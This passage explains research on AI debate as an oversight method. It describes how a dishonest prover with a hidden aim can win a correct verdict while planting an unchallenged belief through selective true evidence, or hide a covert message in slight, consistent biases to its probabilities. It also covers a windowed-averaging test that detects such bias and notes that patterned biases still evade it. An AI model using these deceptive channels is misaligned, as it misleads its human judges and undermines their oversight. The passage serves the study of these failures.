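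A correct verdict doesn't make everything in the debate trustworthy. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a prover that wants to win but also has a hidden aim. It has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and it can do so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody has asked about the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may come away with a belief about the cause that no opponent had a reason to challenge.

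They prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human answers, in which small errors in the prover's predicted probabilities go unchallenged. A dishonest prover can raise every probability slightly if its hidden message is "neglect" and lower every one slightly if it isn't. If each change has size Δ and there are T steps, the information the transcript reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the whole message.

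For a computation with sensitivity K = 1, the proof allows changes of up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on who wins. At that size, the prover needs on the order of six million steps to convey one "yes" or "no", so this channel matters only in very long debates. Choosing which true facts to present, as in the bridge example, could influence a judge much sooner, but the proof doesn't measure how much people's beliefs would change.

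As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object if the prover's probabilities are too high or too low on average over the last W steps. The smallest detectable change shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, so averaging over about 260 steps is enough to catch the change of 0.04 points. The judge has to do more work, and the test finds only errors that persist in one direction. A prover that raised some probabilities and lowered others in a prearranged pattern could still pass.

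The city could therefore close the bridge based on the verdict. Before suing the maintenance contractor, it would need a separate debate about whether neglect caused the damage, in which an opponent is rewarded for showing another cause.
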